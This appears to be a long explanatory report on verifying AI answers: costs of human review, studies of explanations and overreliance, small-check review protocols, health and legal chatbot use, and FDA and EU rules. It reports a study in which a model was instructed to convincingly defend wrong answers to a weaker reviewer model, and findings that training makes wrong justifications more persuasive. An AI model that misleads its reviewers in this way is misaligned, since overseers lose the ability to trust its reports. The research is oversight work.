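Even with perfect reviewers, reading 105 records to catch seven errors is worth the expense only if an error costs at least 15 times as much as a review.

Reviewers may also reject correct answers. If an error costs 100 times as much as a review, a wrongful rejection costs ten times as much as a review, and reviewers reject 5% of the 96 correct answers, the required share rises from 34% to 39%.

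*q* has to be estimated from errors that the verifier has missed, which may be unusually hard to find. If Theoria accepted an answer because it misread the question, the rest of the record may look fine to a reviewer too. A test with planted errors that Theoria hasn't checked could therefore overstate how effective reviewers would be in practice.

### Reviewing the opaque judge's answers too

A hospital that can afford to have people review records could also have them review the answers an opaque judge accepts. Suppose these reviewers catch a share *p* of the errors at a cost of *t* per answer. The record is then better when

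9(1 − *q*)*L* + 105*r* < 7(1 − *p*)*L* + 105*t*

or

*q* > (2 + 7*p*)/9 + 105(*r* − *t*)/(9*L*)

Because the version with a record starts with two extra errors, the record must help reviewers catch a larger share of errors to make up for them. If both kinds of review cost the same, reviewers who catch half the errors without a record would have to catch more than 61% with one, and reviewers who catch only 20% without a record would have to catch more than 38%.

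A record could still be worthwhile if it saves enough time. Suppose an error does as much harm as 100 units of review work, reading a record takes 1 unit (*r* = 1), and reviewing an answer without a record takes 3 (*t* = 3) because the reviewer has to reconstruct the argument. If reviewers catch half the errors without a record, they need to catch only 38% with one to justify using it. If the record is so long that reading it takes twice as much work as reviewing the plain answer (*r* = 2 and *t* = 1), they need to catch 73%.

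The hospital should also compare the record with an opaque judge whose answers nobody reviews. Reviewing them is worthwhile only when 7*pL* is greater than 105*t*, so when an error costs 100 times as much as a review, reviewers have to catch more than 15% of the errors. If they can't, the hospital should use the first formula.

### Uncertain counts and different kinds of error

The difference between 9 and 7 errors is well within chance, so the figure of 34% is much less exact than it looks. For a verifier with a record that passes *b* errors and an opaque judge that passes *a*, with *n* accepted answers each, the general condition is

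*q* > 1 − *a*/*b* + *nr*/(*bL*)

If each verifier really passes 8 errors, and an error costs 100 times as much as a review, reviewers need to catch 13% of Theoria's errors for its record to be the better choice. The 95% interval for Theoria's precision corresponds to roughly 5 to 16 errors among 105 answers. If Theoria passes 16 errors and the judge passes 7, reviewers would have to catch 63%. If Theoria passes 5, its record would be better even if reviewers caught none. Saldivar and Slivinski's test is too small to show which of these cases applies.

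The result is therefore no reason to prefer one verifier over another for its accuracy. If nobody reads the records, a developer who chooses Theoria pays for many more model calls and, on this evidence, gets no fewer errors. A record that people read only after a complaint may still help them find and fix the mistake, but the calculation does not include that benefit.

The choice may be clearer when a developer knows what kinds of error to expect, because most of the step checks' advantage in the test with planted errors came from hidden premises. Suppose 100 faulty arguments reach each verifier and half contain a hidden premise. At the miss rates in that test, the step checks would miss about 6 and the overall judgement about 22, so the step checks would be better even without human review. If none of the arguments had a hidden premise, the step checks would miss about 3 and the overall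 judgement about 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

However, planted errors may be easier to catch than a model's own mistakes. The step checks missed 5% of the planted errors, but Theoria accepted 8 of the solver's 30 wrong answers to the expert questions, or 27%. Most of the answers it accepted on those questions were in mathematics, where a well-posed question should state everything needed to solve it. Questions from patients or clients, like the parent's question about syrup, are more likely to leave out something important. A developer could find out how often this matters by having people read a sample of the model's wrong answers and count those that rest on a hidden premise.

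## Whether people can use the reasons a verifier shows

If an error costs 100 times as much as a review, readers would have to catch about a third of the wrong answers for Theoria's records to be worthwhile. Before chatbots became common, researchers were already studying whether people catch errors when a model shows its reasons.

Most of their studies concern reliance. Overreliance means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) gives the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is that people rely on the model when it is right and on themselves when it is wrong. A more demanding goal is complementary performance, where a person and a model together do better than either alone.

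### Explanations often increase agreement

Bansal and colleagues (2021) studied people who judged the sentiment of texts and answered logical reasoning questions with a model's help. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reports that people and model together did better than either alone, both when people saw explanations and when they saw only the model's answer and its confidence. The explanations therefore had no clear benefit. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites the study among several in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether it was right or wrong.

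When people agree with a model more often, their judgement can appear to have improved. If a model is right 90% of the time and a person 70%, the person can reach 90% by accepting every answer without checking any. Fok and Weld point out that in one group of studies where explanations improved people's decisions, the model was far more accurate than the people, and no human-model team did better than the model alone. If the model is less accurate than the person, accepting every answer makes decisions worse.

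Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are meant to make people think before accepting an answer, for example by asking for their own answer first. According to Zhang and colleagues, these reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. But Zhu and colleagues list them among interventions that reduced overreliance without making reliance more appropriate. This can happen when people become suspicious of every answer and so reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

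According to Zhang and colleagues, Si and colleagues (2024) found that explanations written by language models helped people check facts more efficiently but also led them to accept convincingly wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people thought aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. Explanations, sources and inconsistencies in its responses all seemed to influence them, so the researchers varied these three features in a controlled experiment. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) cite that work in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* as evidence that explanations can increase reliance on wrong outputs. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites evidence that people's attitudes towards AI predict error detection better than demographics do, and that people who view AI favourably rely on it too much.

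Even an answer without an explanation can influence a reviewer. In a column for the Hindustan Times, Tallam describes an experiment in which crowdworkers labelled items with or without a model's suggestions. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. When researchers then tested the same model against those labels, its score was inflated. A calibrated judge's measured error rates also depend on human labels, so the people who label the sample shouldn't see the judge's verdict first.

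### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Suppose a model says there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the model or solve the maze themselves. If the model highlights the path, the person can follow it in seconds and has to search only if it crosses a wall. The person and the model can then do better together than either alone, even if the model is less accurate than the person.

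The highlighted path works like a certificate, a comparison Fok and Weld also make. It has a similar limitation, since the maze may have another way through even if that path is faulty.

Most explanations in earlier experiments listed the factors that influenced the model, such as a defendant's age or certain words in a review. Fok and Weld collected 29 comparisons from published studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the 24 in which it didn't, 21 showed no complementary performance, and the other three (two of them from Bansal and colleagues) showed it with or without the explanations.

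These results fit the thesis well, but they aren't an independent test of it, because Fok and Weld developed the thesis to make sense of them and decided which explanations enabled verification. The tasks also differ, since a person can check a maze or a trivia answer, but no explanation can show today whether a defendant will be arrested next year. Fok and Weld accept this and conclude that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

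They also think that faithfulness hardly matters when someone has to decide a single case.

### The formats people prefer

A developer might choose how a language model presents its reasoning by asking users which format they like. Lim and colleagues tested six formats with 50 participants, including a bare answer, a plain chain of thought, a plan followed by its execution, and a list of subproblems solved in order. GPT-5 produced all the reasoning. From 140 candidate problems, the researchers kept the 27 on which all six formats led to the right answer, so that differences in accuracy wouldn't affect the comparison. They then planted one error in each of 42 pieces of reasoning and asked participants to find it.

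Participants preferred reasoning presented as plans or subproblems, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in a plain chain of thought. With the formats they preferred, they also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often, and they had high trust in the reasoning but little willingness to check it.

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because only two of the six formats contained planted errors for questions that required combining facts from several documents. A total across all questions therefore partly reflects the type of question, so Lim and colleagues also report each type separately. Theoria requires a justification for every step, and none of the six formats did. The study is evidence that dividing an argument into parts isn't enough, but it doesn't show that step records fail.

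More readable layouts can still help people find errors, according to a 2026 study cited by Zhu and colleagues, *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. Developers have to measure error detection directly, because users may prefer layouts that don't improve it.

### Measuring whether reasons expose errors

Zhu and colleagues define error verifiability as how well a justification lets a reader tell whether an answer is correct. To measure it, they get one verdict from a rater who sees only the question and answer, and another from a rater who also sees the justification. They sort the answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the first rater accepted it. They calculate how often the second rater is correct in each group, then average the four rates to get the score, *v*_bal.

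Weighting the four groups equally prevents an accurate model from getting a high score just because most of its answers are right. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, because they judge both groups of right answers correctly and both groups of wrong answers incorrectly.

Most of the raters were language models, but Zhu and colleagues also ran a study with people. Nineteen university students who had passed a screening test judged answers to competition-level mathematics problems, about half of them wrong. They had up to four minutes for each answer and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. Each figure comes from at most 152 judgements, so the difference is about four judgements and could easily be chance.

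These students could often work out the answer themselves, so the justification added little. When language models had to judge the answer without reasoning first, the justification raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%, about the same as the 85.0% they achieved by reasoning for themselves. Justifications may therefore mainly help readers who can't or don't work out the answer themselves. Many people who ask a model about medicine or law are in that position, but the study included no such people.

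Half the answers were wrong, so an accuracy of 80.9% means that the students caught at least about 62% of the errors, well above the third that would be needed with Theoria's records. But the students saw errors often, and their pay depended on their accuracy. Fewer than one in ten of the answers Theoria accepted were wrong, and a reviewer who has just read twenty sound records may read the next one less carefully. The students also did at least as well without the justifications, whereas a record has to help reviewers do better than they would without it.

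### Better models and more convincing mistakes

Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models through training, using three language models as raters. The table gives the results for Tulu 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems. Imitation training teaches a model to copy example answers, and preference training then makes it more likely to write the kind of answer judges preferred.

| | Before further training | After imitation training | After preference training | Final release |
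|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions answered correctly | 32% | 66% | 82% | 88% |
| Raters correct on wrong answers they had accepted | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Raters correct on wrong answers they had rejected | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Raters correct on right answers they had rejected | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Raters correct on right answers they had accepted | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
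| *v*_bal | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Preference training made the model more accurate but made its errors harder to catch. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training makes all justifications more fluent, including those for wrong answers, and so removes cues that readers could have used to spot errors.

The broader claim that training leaves verifiability unchanged or makes it worse is too strong. For both models, the score was higher in the final release than at the start on all four test sets, mainly because raters became much better at recognising right answers. But in every case, raters also became less likely to reject a wrong answer that they had rejected without the justification.

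Zhu and colleagues then compared seven models and found that the more accurate ones tended to have lower scores. On MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice questions, OLMo 2 7B was right 56% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 83%. When raters had rejected a wrong answer from OLMo 2, they still rejected it 84% of the time after reading the justification. For DeepSeek-V3 they did so only 28% of the time, so its justifications appear to have led them to abandon a correct verdict in most cases.

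The procedure may account for some of this, because the raters could reason in writing before the first verdict but not before the second. Stronger models also tend to make their mistakes on harder questions, where a small rater would struggle with any justification. On mathematics, there were hardly any mistakes to judge. DeepSeek-V3 got 98.5% of the competition problems right, which leaves about three errors in a sample of 200. Llama 4 Maverick got 90% of the same problems right and had the highest verifiability score of the seven models, so accuracy and verifiability don't always conflict.

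### Adding information to a justification

The researchers tried to improve justifications without changing the answers. Asking a model to rewrite the justifications as numbered steps, in a more professional style or in simpler language didn't reliably help. On school mathematics, all three rewrites lowered the score for every model tested. Raters caught 38% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B that they had first accepted when the justification used numbered steps, compared with 56% when they saw the original text. Making a model sound less confident when it was uncertain didn't help much either, because models often fail to detect their own errors.

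Two methods worked better, and both brought in new information. In reflect-and-rephrase, a model compares the answer with several other attempts at the same question, then rewrites the justification and marks the steps where the attempts disagree as uncertain. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08 on mathematics, mostly by exposing wrong answers. It didn't help consistently on factual questions, and for one model it lowered the score by 0.07.

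For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues used a method called oracle-rephrase. A model lists the claims in the justification, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges each one. The rewritten text has a visible note beside any claim that Claude judged wrong or couldn't verify. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09.

The gains from oracle-rephrase are weaker evidence for inspectability than they seem, because a rater who reads a note saying a claim is wrong can believe the note without checking the claim, and the note comes from an opaque judge. To make the claim checkable, the note would have to point to evidence, such as a passage in a reference work. All the gains also come from language models acting as raters, and people might respond differently.

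### Review as a series of small checks

When the evidence is too long to read, a reviewer can check parts of it. Zhang and colleagues model this as an interactive proof with a human verifier who has limited time and sometimes makes mistakes. In the earlier conference schedule example, the organiser picks requirements at random and checks each one against the records.

Let *d* be the chance that a correctly executed check exposes a false claim, *c* the chance that the reviewer executes a check correctly, and *a* the chance that the model supplies what a check of a true claim needs. If these are the same in every round, then for a review of *n* checks, all of which have to pass:

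chance of accepting a false claim ≤ (1 − *cd*)ⁿ

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (*ac*)ⁿ

The first bound holds no matter how the model adapts its replies. Both bounds shrink as *n* grows, so more checks protect better against false claims but also make a true claim more likely to fail.

Suppose a false claim fails 10% of random checks and the model always supplies the right records. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, a false claim has a 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, chance of passing 29 checks. Now suppose the reviewer does each check correctly 99% of the time, and any mistake on a true claim leads to its rejection. A true claim then passes all 29 checks about 75% of the time. If the reviewer is right on only 95% of checks, it passes about 23% of the time. Mistakes also let some false claims through, so this second reviewer needs 31 checks to keep a false claim's chance of passing below 5%. A true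 claim passes all 31 only 20% of the time.

To accept 90% of true claims after 29 checks, the reviewer would have to execute about 99.6% of the checks correctly. A reviewer who executes 99% correctly can make at most ten checks and still accept 90% of true claims. Ten checks aren't enough to catch the false claims, so no length of review meets both targets for this reviewer.

The protocol rejects a claim at the first failed check, so a single misreading by the reviewer can cause a true claim to be rejected. Suppose the reviewer in the illustration who is right 95% of the time repeats every failed check and rejects the claim only if the check fails again. With 32 checks, the risk of accepting a false claim stays below 5% and a true claim passes about 92% of the time. Repeating checks works only if the mistakes are independent, because a reviewer who has misunderstood a requirement will misapply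 it both times.

Stronger checks help even more. If a false claim fails half the checks instead of a tenth, five checks are enough, and a true claim passes all five 95% of the time when the reviewer is right 99% of the time. When checks are weak, random sampling can take more work than checking everything. For a schedule with 100 requirements and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, Zhang and colleagues calculate that random sampling would need 332 passed checks, while going through the whole list once takes 100.

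The guarantee also depends on a complete list of requirements. Tallam's column gives the example of a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a scheme but leaves out the application deadline. A reviewer who samples only the statements in the answer will find nothing wrong, however many they check. To catch the omission, the reviewer needs a separate list of what an applicant has to know.

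### When it pays to split a review

Small checks are useful when a complete check is too demanding to carry out reliably. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a claim that multiplying two tables of numbers, **A** and **B**, gives a third, **C**. Instead of redoing the multiplication, the reviewer could pick a random column of zeros and ones, *t*, and compare **A**(**B***t*) with **C***t*, which takes much less arithmetic. If **C** is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time.

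| Method | Chance of accepting a false claim, at most | Chance of accepting a true claim, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

With the same total effort, only the five random checks meet the targets of 5% and 90%. But the figures depend on assumptions about how mentally demanding each method is. When Zhang and colleagues halve the assumed load of the full multiplication, that method also meets both targets.

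Experiments with people are less encouraging. In those by Saunders and colleagues (2020, cited by Zhang and colleagues), each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. A step in prose is much harder to judge than an entry in a timetable, and someone who sees it alone may not know how the rest of the argument depends on it.

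### Simulations without people

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which a second language model replaces the human reviewer. The first model gives an answer and supporting claims, and the second challenges the claims, then accepts or rejects the answer. The table counts only answers that the second model accepted and the first had not changed. These results draw on earlier work by Sedoc and colleagues (2026), with questions from GPQA Diamond and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

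| Answering model and reviewing model | Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini | GPQA | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | HLE | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
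| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | HLE | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On GPQA, acceptance by Claude Haiku 4.5 was a useful sign that an answer was right. On the harder HLE questions it was not, since Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood. A person questioning a model about an unfamiliar subject could easily do the same.

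Zhang and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong answer to each of the 198 GPQA questions. Haiku, the reviewer, accepted 12 of these answers. It accepted 18 when Sonnet was also told that the reviewer was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, but the difference could be chance.

None of this tests the bounds, because the reviewing model chose its own questions and could accept an answer without asking any. The probability that its checks would expose a false claim is therefore unknown. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that people can do the proposed checks reliably. They suggest an experiment that gives people the same claims and amount of time under three conditions: reviewing the whole claim at once, making small checks with all the evidence in front of them, and making small checks with evidence that the model supplies on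 request. Comparing the first two would show whether splitting the review helps, and comparing the last two would show whether questioning the model helps.

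## Verification and trust in everyday use

Participants in these studies checked answers because researchers asked them to. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has no such instruction, may not know enough to spot a mistake, and probably wants to spend only a minute or two on it. Many people are in this position. OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

About half of US adults use chatbots, and about one adult in four does so daily, according to a February survey of 5,119 adults (Pew Research Center, 2026). In Pew's June survey of 3,488 adults, 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight medical reasons, according to *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026). A quarter of all adults use them to diagnose symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

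Of these health users, 47% find the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not helpful. These ratings don't show that the answers are right, because someone who never learns that a diagnosis was wrong may well call it helpful. Kikuchi and colleagues also cite a Pew report from April, in which people who got health information from chatbots or social media were more likely to call these sources convenient than accurate.

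Many people use chatbots without trusting the companies behind them. Good Morning America reports a CNN poll in which 69% of Americans said they trust AI developers "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for users. Adults who are more concerned than excited about AI are less likely to use chatbots for health, but 21% still do, compared with 60% of those who are more excited.

Suppose each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion users gets one answer a week that matters, and checking it takes two minutes. Checking them all would take 40 million hours a week, the full-time work of a million people. If one answer in a thousand is seriously wrong, 1.2 million people receive a serious error each week. If 5% of users check their answers and catch every error in them, 1.14 million errors still go undetected.

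A newspaper can rely on a few careful readers to catch mistakes, because one reader's report can lead to a correction for everyone. A chatbot usually writes each answer for one person, and if that person doesn't check it, probably nobody will. A user who finds a mistake protects only themselves unless they report it and the company acts on the report.

### What products offer as verification

Chatbots may offer several features that seem to verify an answer. They differ in what a third party could re-check.

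| Feature | What the user sees | What a third party could re-check |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A link or reference next to a claim | Whether the source exists and supports the claim |
| Reasoning summary | A short account of how the model reached the answer | Any calculation or quotation in it, but not whether the model really reasoned that way |
| Confidence label | A percentage, or a phrase such as "high confidence" | Nothing about this answer, only the label's past record if the company publishes it |
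| Second model's check | A tick, or a note that another model agreed | Nothing, unless the second model points to evidence |

A citation is useful for verification only if the source exists and supports the claim. A program can check that the source exists by opening the link, but someone has to read it to check that it supports the claim. The source may be about adults when the question was about a child, or it may be a guideline that a newer one has replaced.

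Several citations together can look more reliable than they are. If each of five citations independently has a 90% chance of supporting its claim, all five support their claims only 59% of the time. If exactly one is bad, a reader who opens one at random has a 20% chance of finding it. A reader with time to open only one is therefore better off checking the citation for the claim that would do the most harm if wrong.

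Even this doesn't cover claims that have no citation. In the syrup example, a chatbot might cite a genuine dosage table for the 15 mg per kg figure but nothing for the syrup's strength. A step record would show that gap, whereas a parent reading ordinary prose with links may see one link and assume it covers everything.

A reasoning summary shortens the model's working, which may itself leave out what influenced the model, as the experiments with planted hints showed. The summary can still be useful if it includes a line such as "assuming 250 mg per 5 ml", which the parent can compare with the label on the bottle.

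An outsider could test a confidence label with their own questions. But even a reliable label, like a calibrated judge's score, doesn't show the parent what to check. A second model's approval doesn't either, and both models may make the same mistake.

### Citations in court

Lawyers depend on citations more than most people, and courts can readily check them. *Attorney Accountability Is the Missing Layer in Legal AI* (2026), an opinion article in the National Law Review, describes *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a court sanctioned lawyers for submitting AI-generated citations to nonexistent cases. According to the article, courts have objected to lawyers' failure to verify the output, not to their use of AI. It also quotes American Bar Association guidance that a lawyer is "fully responsible" for the work, however much they choose to review it.

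An invented case in a court filing is among the easiest errors to prove, because anyone with a legal database can search for it and the opposing lawyer has good reason to. A real case that doesn't support the argument it's cited for is harder to catch, because someone has to read the judgment. A tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice has no opposing lawyer to check the answer, and may never discover either kind of error.

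The article proposes that legal software record which lawyer approved each piece of AI-generated work, and when. Other lawyers in the firm could then reuse the work. The record usefully gives the client someone to hold responsible, but a name and a date are not evidence that the work is correct. A lawyer in a hurry can approve a brief without opening any cases. For the approval to be inspectable, the record would also have to list the cases the lawyer opened and the passages that support each claim. A colleague could then repeat the check in a few minutes.

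### A court case about a chatbot's reasons

In April 2025 the US government ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history and philosophy. Scholars' associations and grant holders sued. The May 7 ruling by federal judge McMahon (2026) in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* describes how two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body, chose which grants to end.

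One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants that NEH staff had not linked to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and required a yes or no with a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. One project was a history of how the plastics industry persuaded cities to change their building codes. ChatGPT answered yes, restated the description and added the tag "#DEI".

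Anyone who compared this explanation with the project description could see that it didn't support the answer. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, noticed the problem in some cases, although nobody had told him that ChatGPT wrote the explanations. He emailed Fox that there was no justification for cancelling the grant if the stated rationale showed no DEI component. Fox and his colleague rejected the recommendation and sent the termination letters under McDonald's name. Being able to check an explanation doesn't protect anyone if the person who finds the fault has no power to act on it. McMahon notes that the government could not identify any case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT and kept the grant.

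The ruling holds that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that they violated the First Amendment by penalising grant holders for their perceived viewpoints. McMahon rejected the government's argument that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing, because ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument". The ruling also holds that DOGE had no legal authority to choose which grants to end. It declares the terminations unlawful and bars the government from enforcing them, but does not order immediate payment. These holdings do not forbid agencies to use language models or set a standard for checking their output.

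The case also shows when a faithful account is essential. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned how the grants were selected for termination or that DOGE had used AI. The court ordered it to produce the rest, and it handed over about 3,700 more. Without them, McMahon writes, the court could not have determined whether the stated justifications reflected the actual decisions. Whether the terminations were lawful depended on why officials made them, so checking the stated reasons on their merits would not have been enough. A grant holder who had only the termination letter, which cited the agency's priorities and the President's agenda, could not have discovered any of this without a court that had the power to demand documents.

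### Medical software that a clinician can check

US medical law already makes inspectability a condition for lighter regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical decision-support software as a device, but Congress exempted software that meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's final guidance on these criteria, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a consultancy's transcript of the version issued on January 29.

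To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines, and support or give recommendations to a health professional. Under the fourth criterion, the software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

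For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, the patients it is for and the information it needs. They should also describe in plain language the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. For each patient, the software should show which relevant facts are known and which are unknown, such as missing values. A dosing tool for pharmacists that followed this advice would show that nobody had entered the syrup's strength.

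Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but the FDA treats it as a device, which may need the agency's clearance or approval. In effect, the law relies on the clinician's own check where possible and otherwise on the regulator's assessment of safety and effectiveness. This is a sensible way to combine inspectable verifiers with well-measured opaque ones, although the guidance is not binding and developers can meet the fourth criterion in other ways.

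The FDA does not accept that a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation in an emergency. It still applies its device rules to software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours, but doesn't intend to enforce them against similar software that predicts longer-term risk. One reason it gives is automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which increases when they have no time to consider other information. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't said which decisions count as time-critical.

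The same reasoning applies to much everyday use of chatbots, where people have little time and usually no medical training. But the exemption doesn't cover software that gives such recommendations to patients or their carers. The guidance treats that software as a device, however clearly it shows its reasons. Covington notes that the guidance is otherwise mainly about software for professionals, and the FDA leaves patients' software to its other policies. Whether a general-purpose chatbot counts as a device depends on its developer's intended use, so the guidance doesn't settle how people who use one to diagnose their symptoms will be protected.

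The fourth criterion also concerns what the software is meant to let clinicians do, not whether they catch its errors. The FDA says only that some developers may need usability tests. Readers often miss errors in reasoning that looks clear, so those tests should include wrong recommendations.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education or access to essential services. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and to supply instructions that cover the systems' accuracy and limits. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system.

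Under Article 86, if an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, has postponed the high-risk rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for systems built into products, such as those covered by EU safety law. The date for Article 86 is less clear because the article creates a right rather than a design rule. But it applies only to systems on the stand-alone list, so people probably can't use it fully until the rules for those systems apply.

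People already have a related right to an explanation of automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused someone a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). According to IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, the company must also describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that people can tell which of their data it used.

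The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation, which a lender can't provide by having a language model write a plausible reason afterwards. A faithful explanation lets a customer object that the lender used an old address or someone else's debt. Companies can't refuse to explain just because the method is a trade secret. Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* (2025) explains that they must then disclose the secret to a court or supervisory authority, which assesses it. An official may therefore see more than the customer does.

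| Rule | Who receives the information | What they must be able to see or do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | Interpret the output and know the system's limits | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing the system | Understand, override and stop it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected by a decision | See the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably December 2027 in full |
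| GDPR, case C-203/22 | The person affected by an automated decision | Understand and challenge the decision | Already applies |
| FDA, fourth criterion | A health professional | Review the basis of each recommendation | Already applies, as a condition of exemption |

The GDPR could change too. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the European Parliament and the member states are still negotiating the European Commission's proposed amendments to it.

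None of these European rights helps the parent with the syrup, because the parent asked a question and acted on the answer, and no organisation made a decision about them. Other duties in the AI Act cover systems that interact directly with people, and the Omnibus did not postpone those, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's regulator, AKOS. But these duties mainly ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, and don't require the machine to show evidence for its answers.

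### Auditing on the public's behalf

An auditor can protect users without checking every answer. If an auditor checks about 3,000 randomly chosen answers and finds no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that the rate of such errors is below one in a thousand. At ten minutes per answer, one person could do this in 500 hours, or about three months, whereas having every user check one answer a week would require a million people.

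A sample can hide large differences between groups of users, though. In the Hindustan Times, Tallam describes Kisan e-Mitra, an Indian government chatbot that answers farmers' queries in eleven languages. If the auditor spread 3,000 answers evenly over those languages, each would get about 273. Finding no errors in one language would show only that its error rate is below about 1.1%, eleven times the limit for the full sample.

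Public bodies that buy AI systems could demand this kind of evidence, but Tallam says hardly anyone in Indian procurement does. A vendor may claim 94% accuracy based on the verdicts of an LLM judge. Suppose the judge accepts 97% of right answers. A score of 94% then means the system is right about 94% of the time if the judge also accepts half of the wrong answers, but only 82% of the time if it accepts 80% of them. The buyer can't tell these cases apart without knowing how the judge compares with human reviewers.

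Tallam therefore proposes that buyers ask five questions:

1. Did people or a model judge the answers?
2. If it was a model, which one, and is it related to the system it judged?
3. What human-judged standard validated the judge, how often did they agree, and over how many cases?
4. Did the vendor supply the test data, or is the data disclosed and kept out of training?
5. Can the buyer rerun the test on its own cases and in its own languages?

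Vendors could answer all five questions on one page, and Tallam thinks that requiring this in public tenders would change their behaviour faster than regulating models would. That may be optimistic, because a vendor can fill in a page as carelessly as it can quote a score. The last question matters most, since a buyer who reruns the test doesn't have to trust the vendor's other answers. Many buyers lack the expertise to rerun a test. India's AI guidelines acknowledge this, according to Tallam, and they assign the IndiaAI Safety Institute to test systems and develop standards. A public institute could run the tests for many buyers.

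Auditors also need realistic questions, and the best source is what people actually ask. But Kikuchi and colleagues found that 26% of those who use chatbots for health are not too or not at all comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, and they might be even less comfortable with an auditor reading it. Invented questions avoid this problem, but the people who write them may include details that real users forget, such as the strength of a syrup. An auditor could instead remove personal details from real questions without adding the information users left out.

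The public may not trust the auditor either. Good Morning America reports a Pew finding that 67% of Americans doubt that their government will regulate AI effectively. An auditor can reduce the need for trust by publishing its questions, the answers and the reasons for each mark, so that others can repeat the marking. Developers could train their models on the published questions, so the auditor would need new questions for each round.

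### What a "verified" label can do

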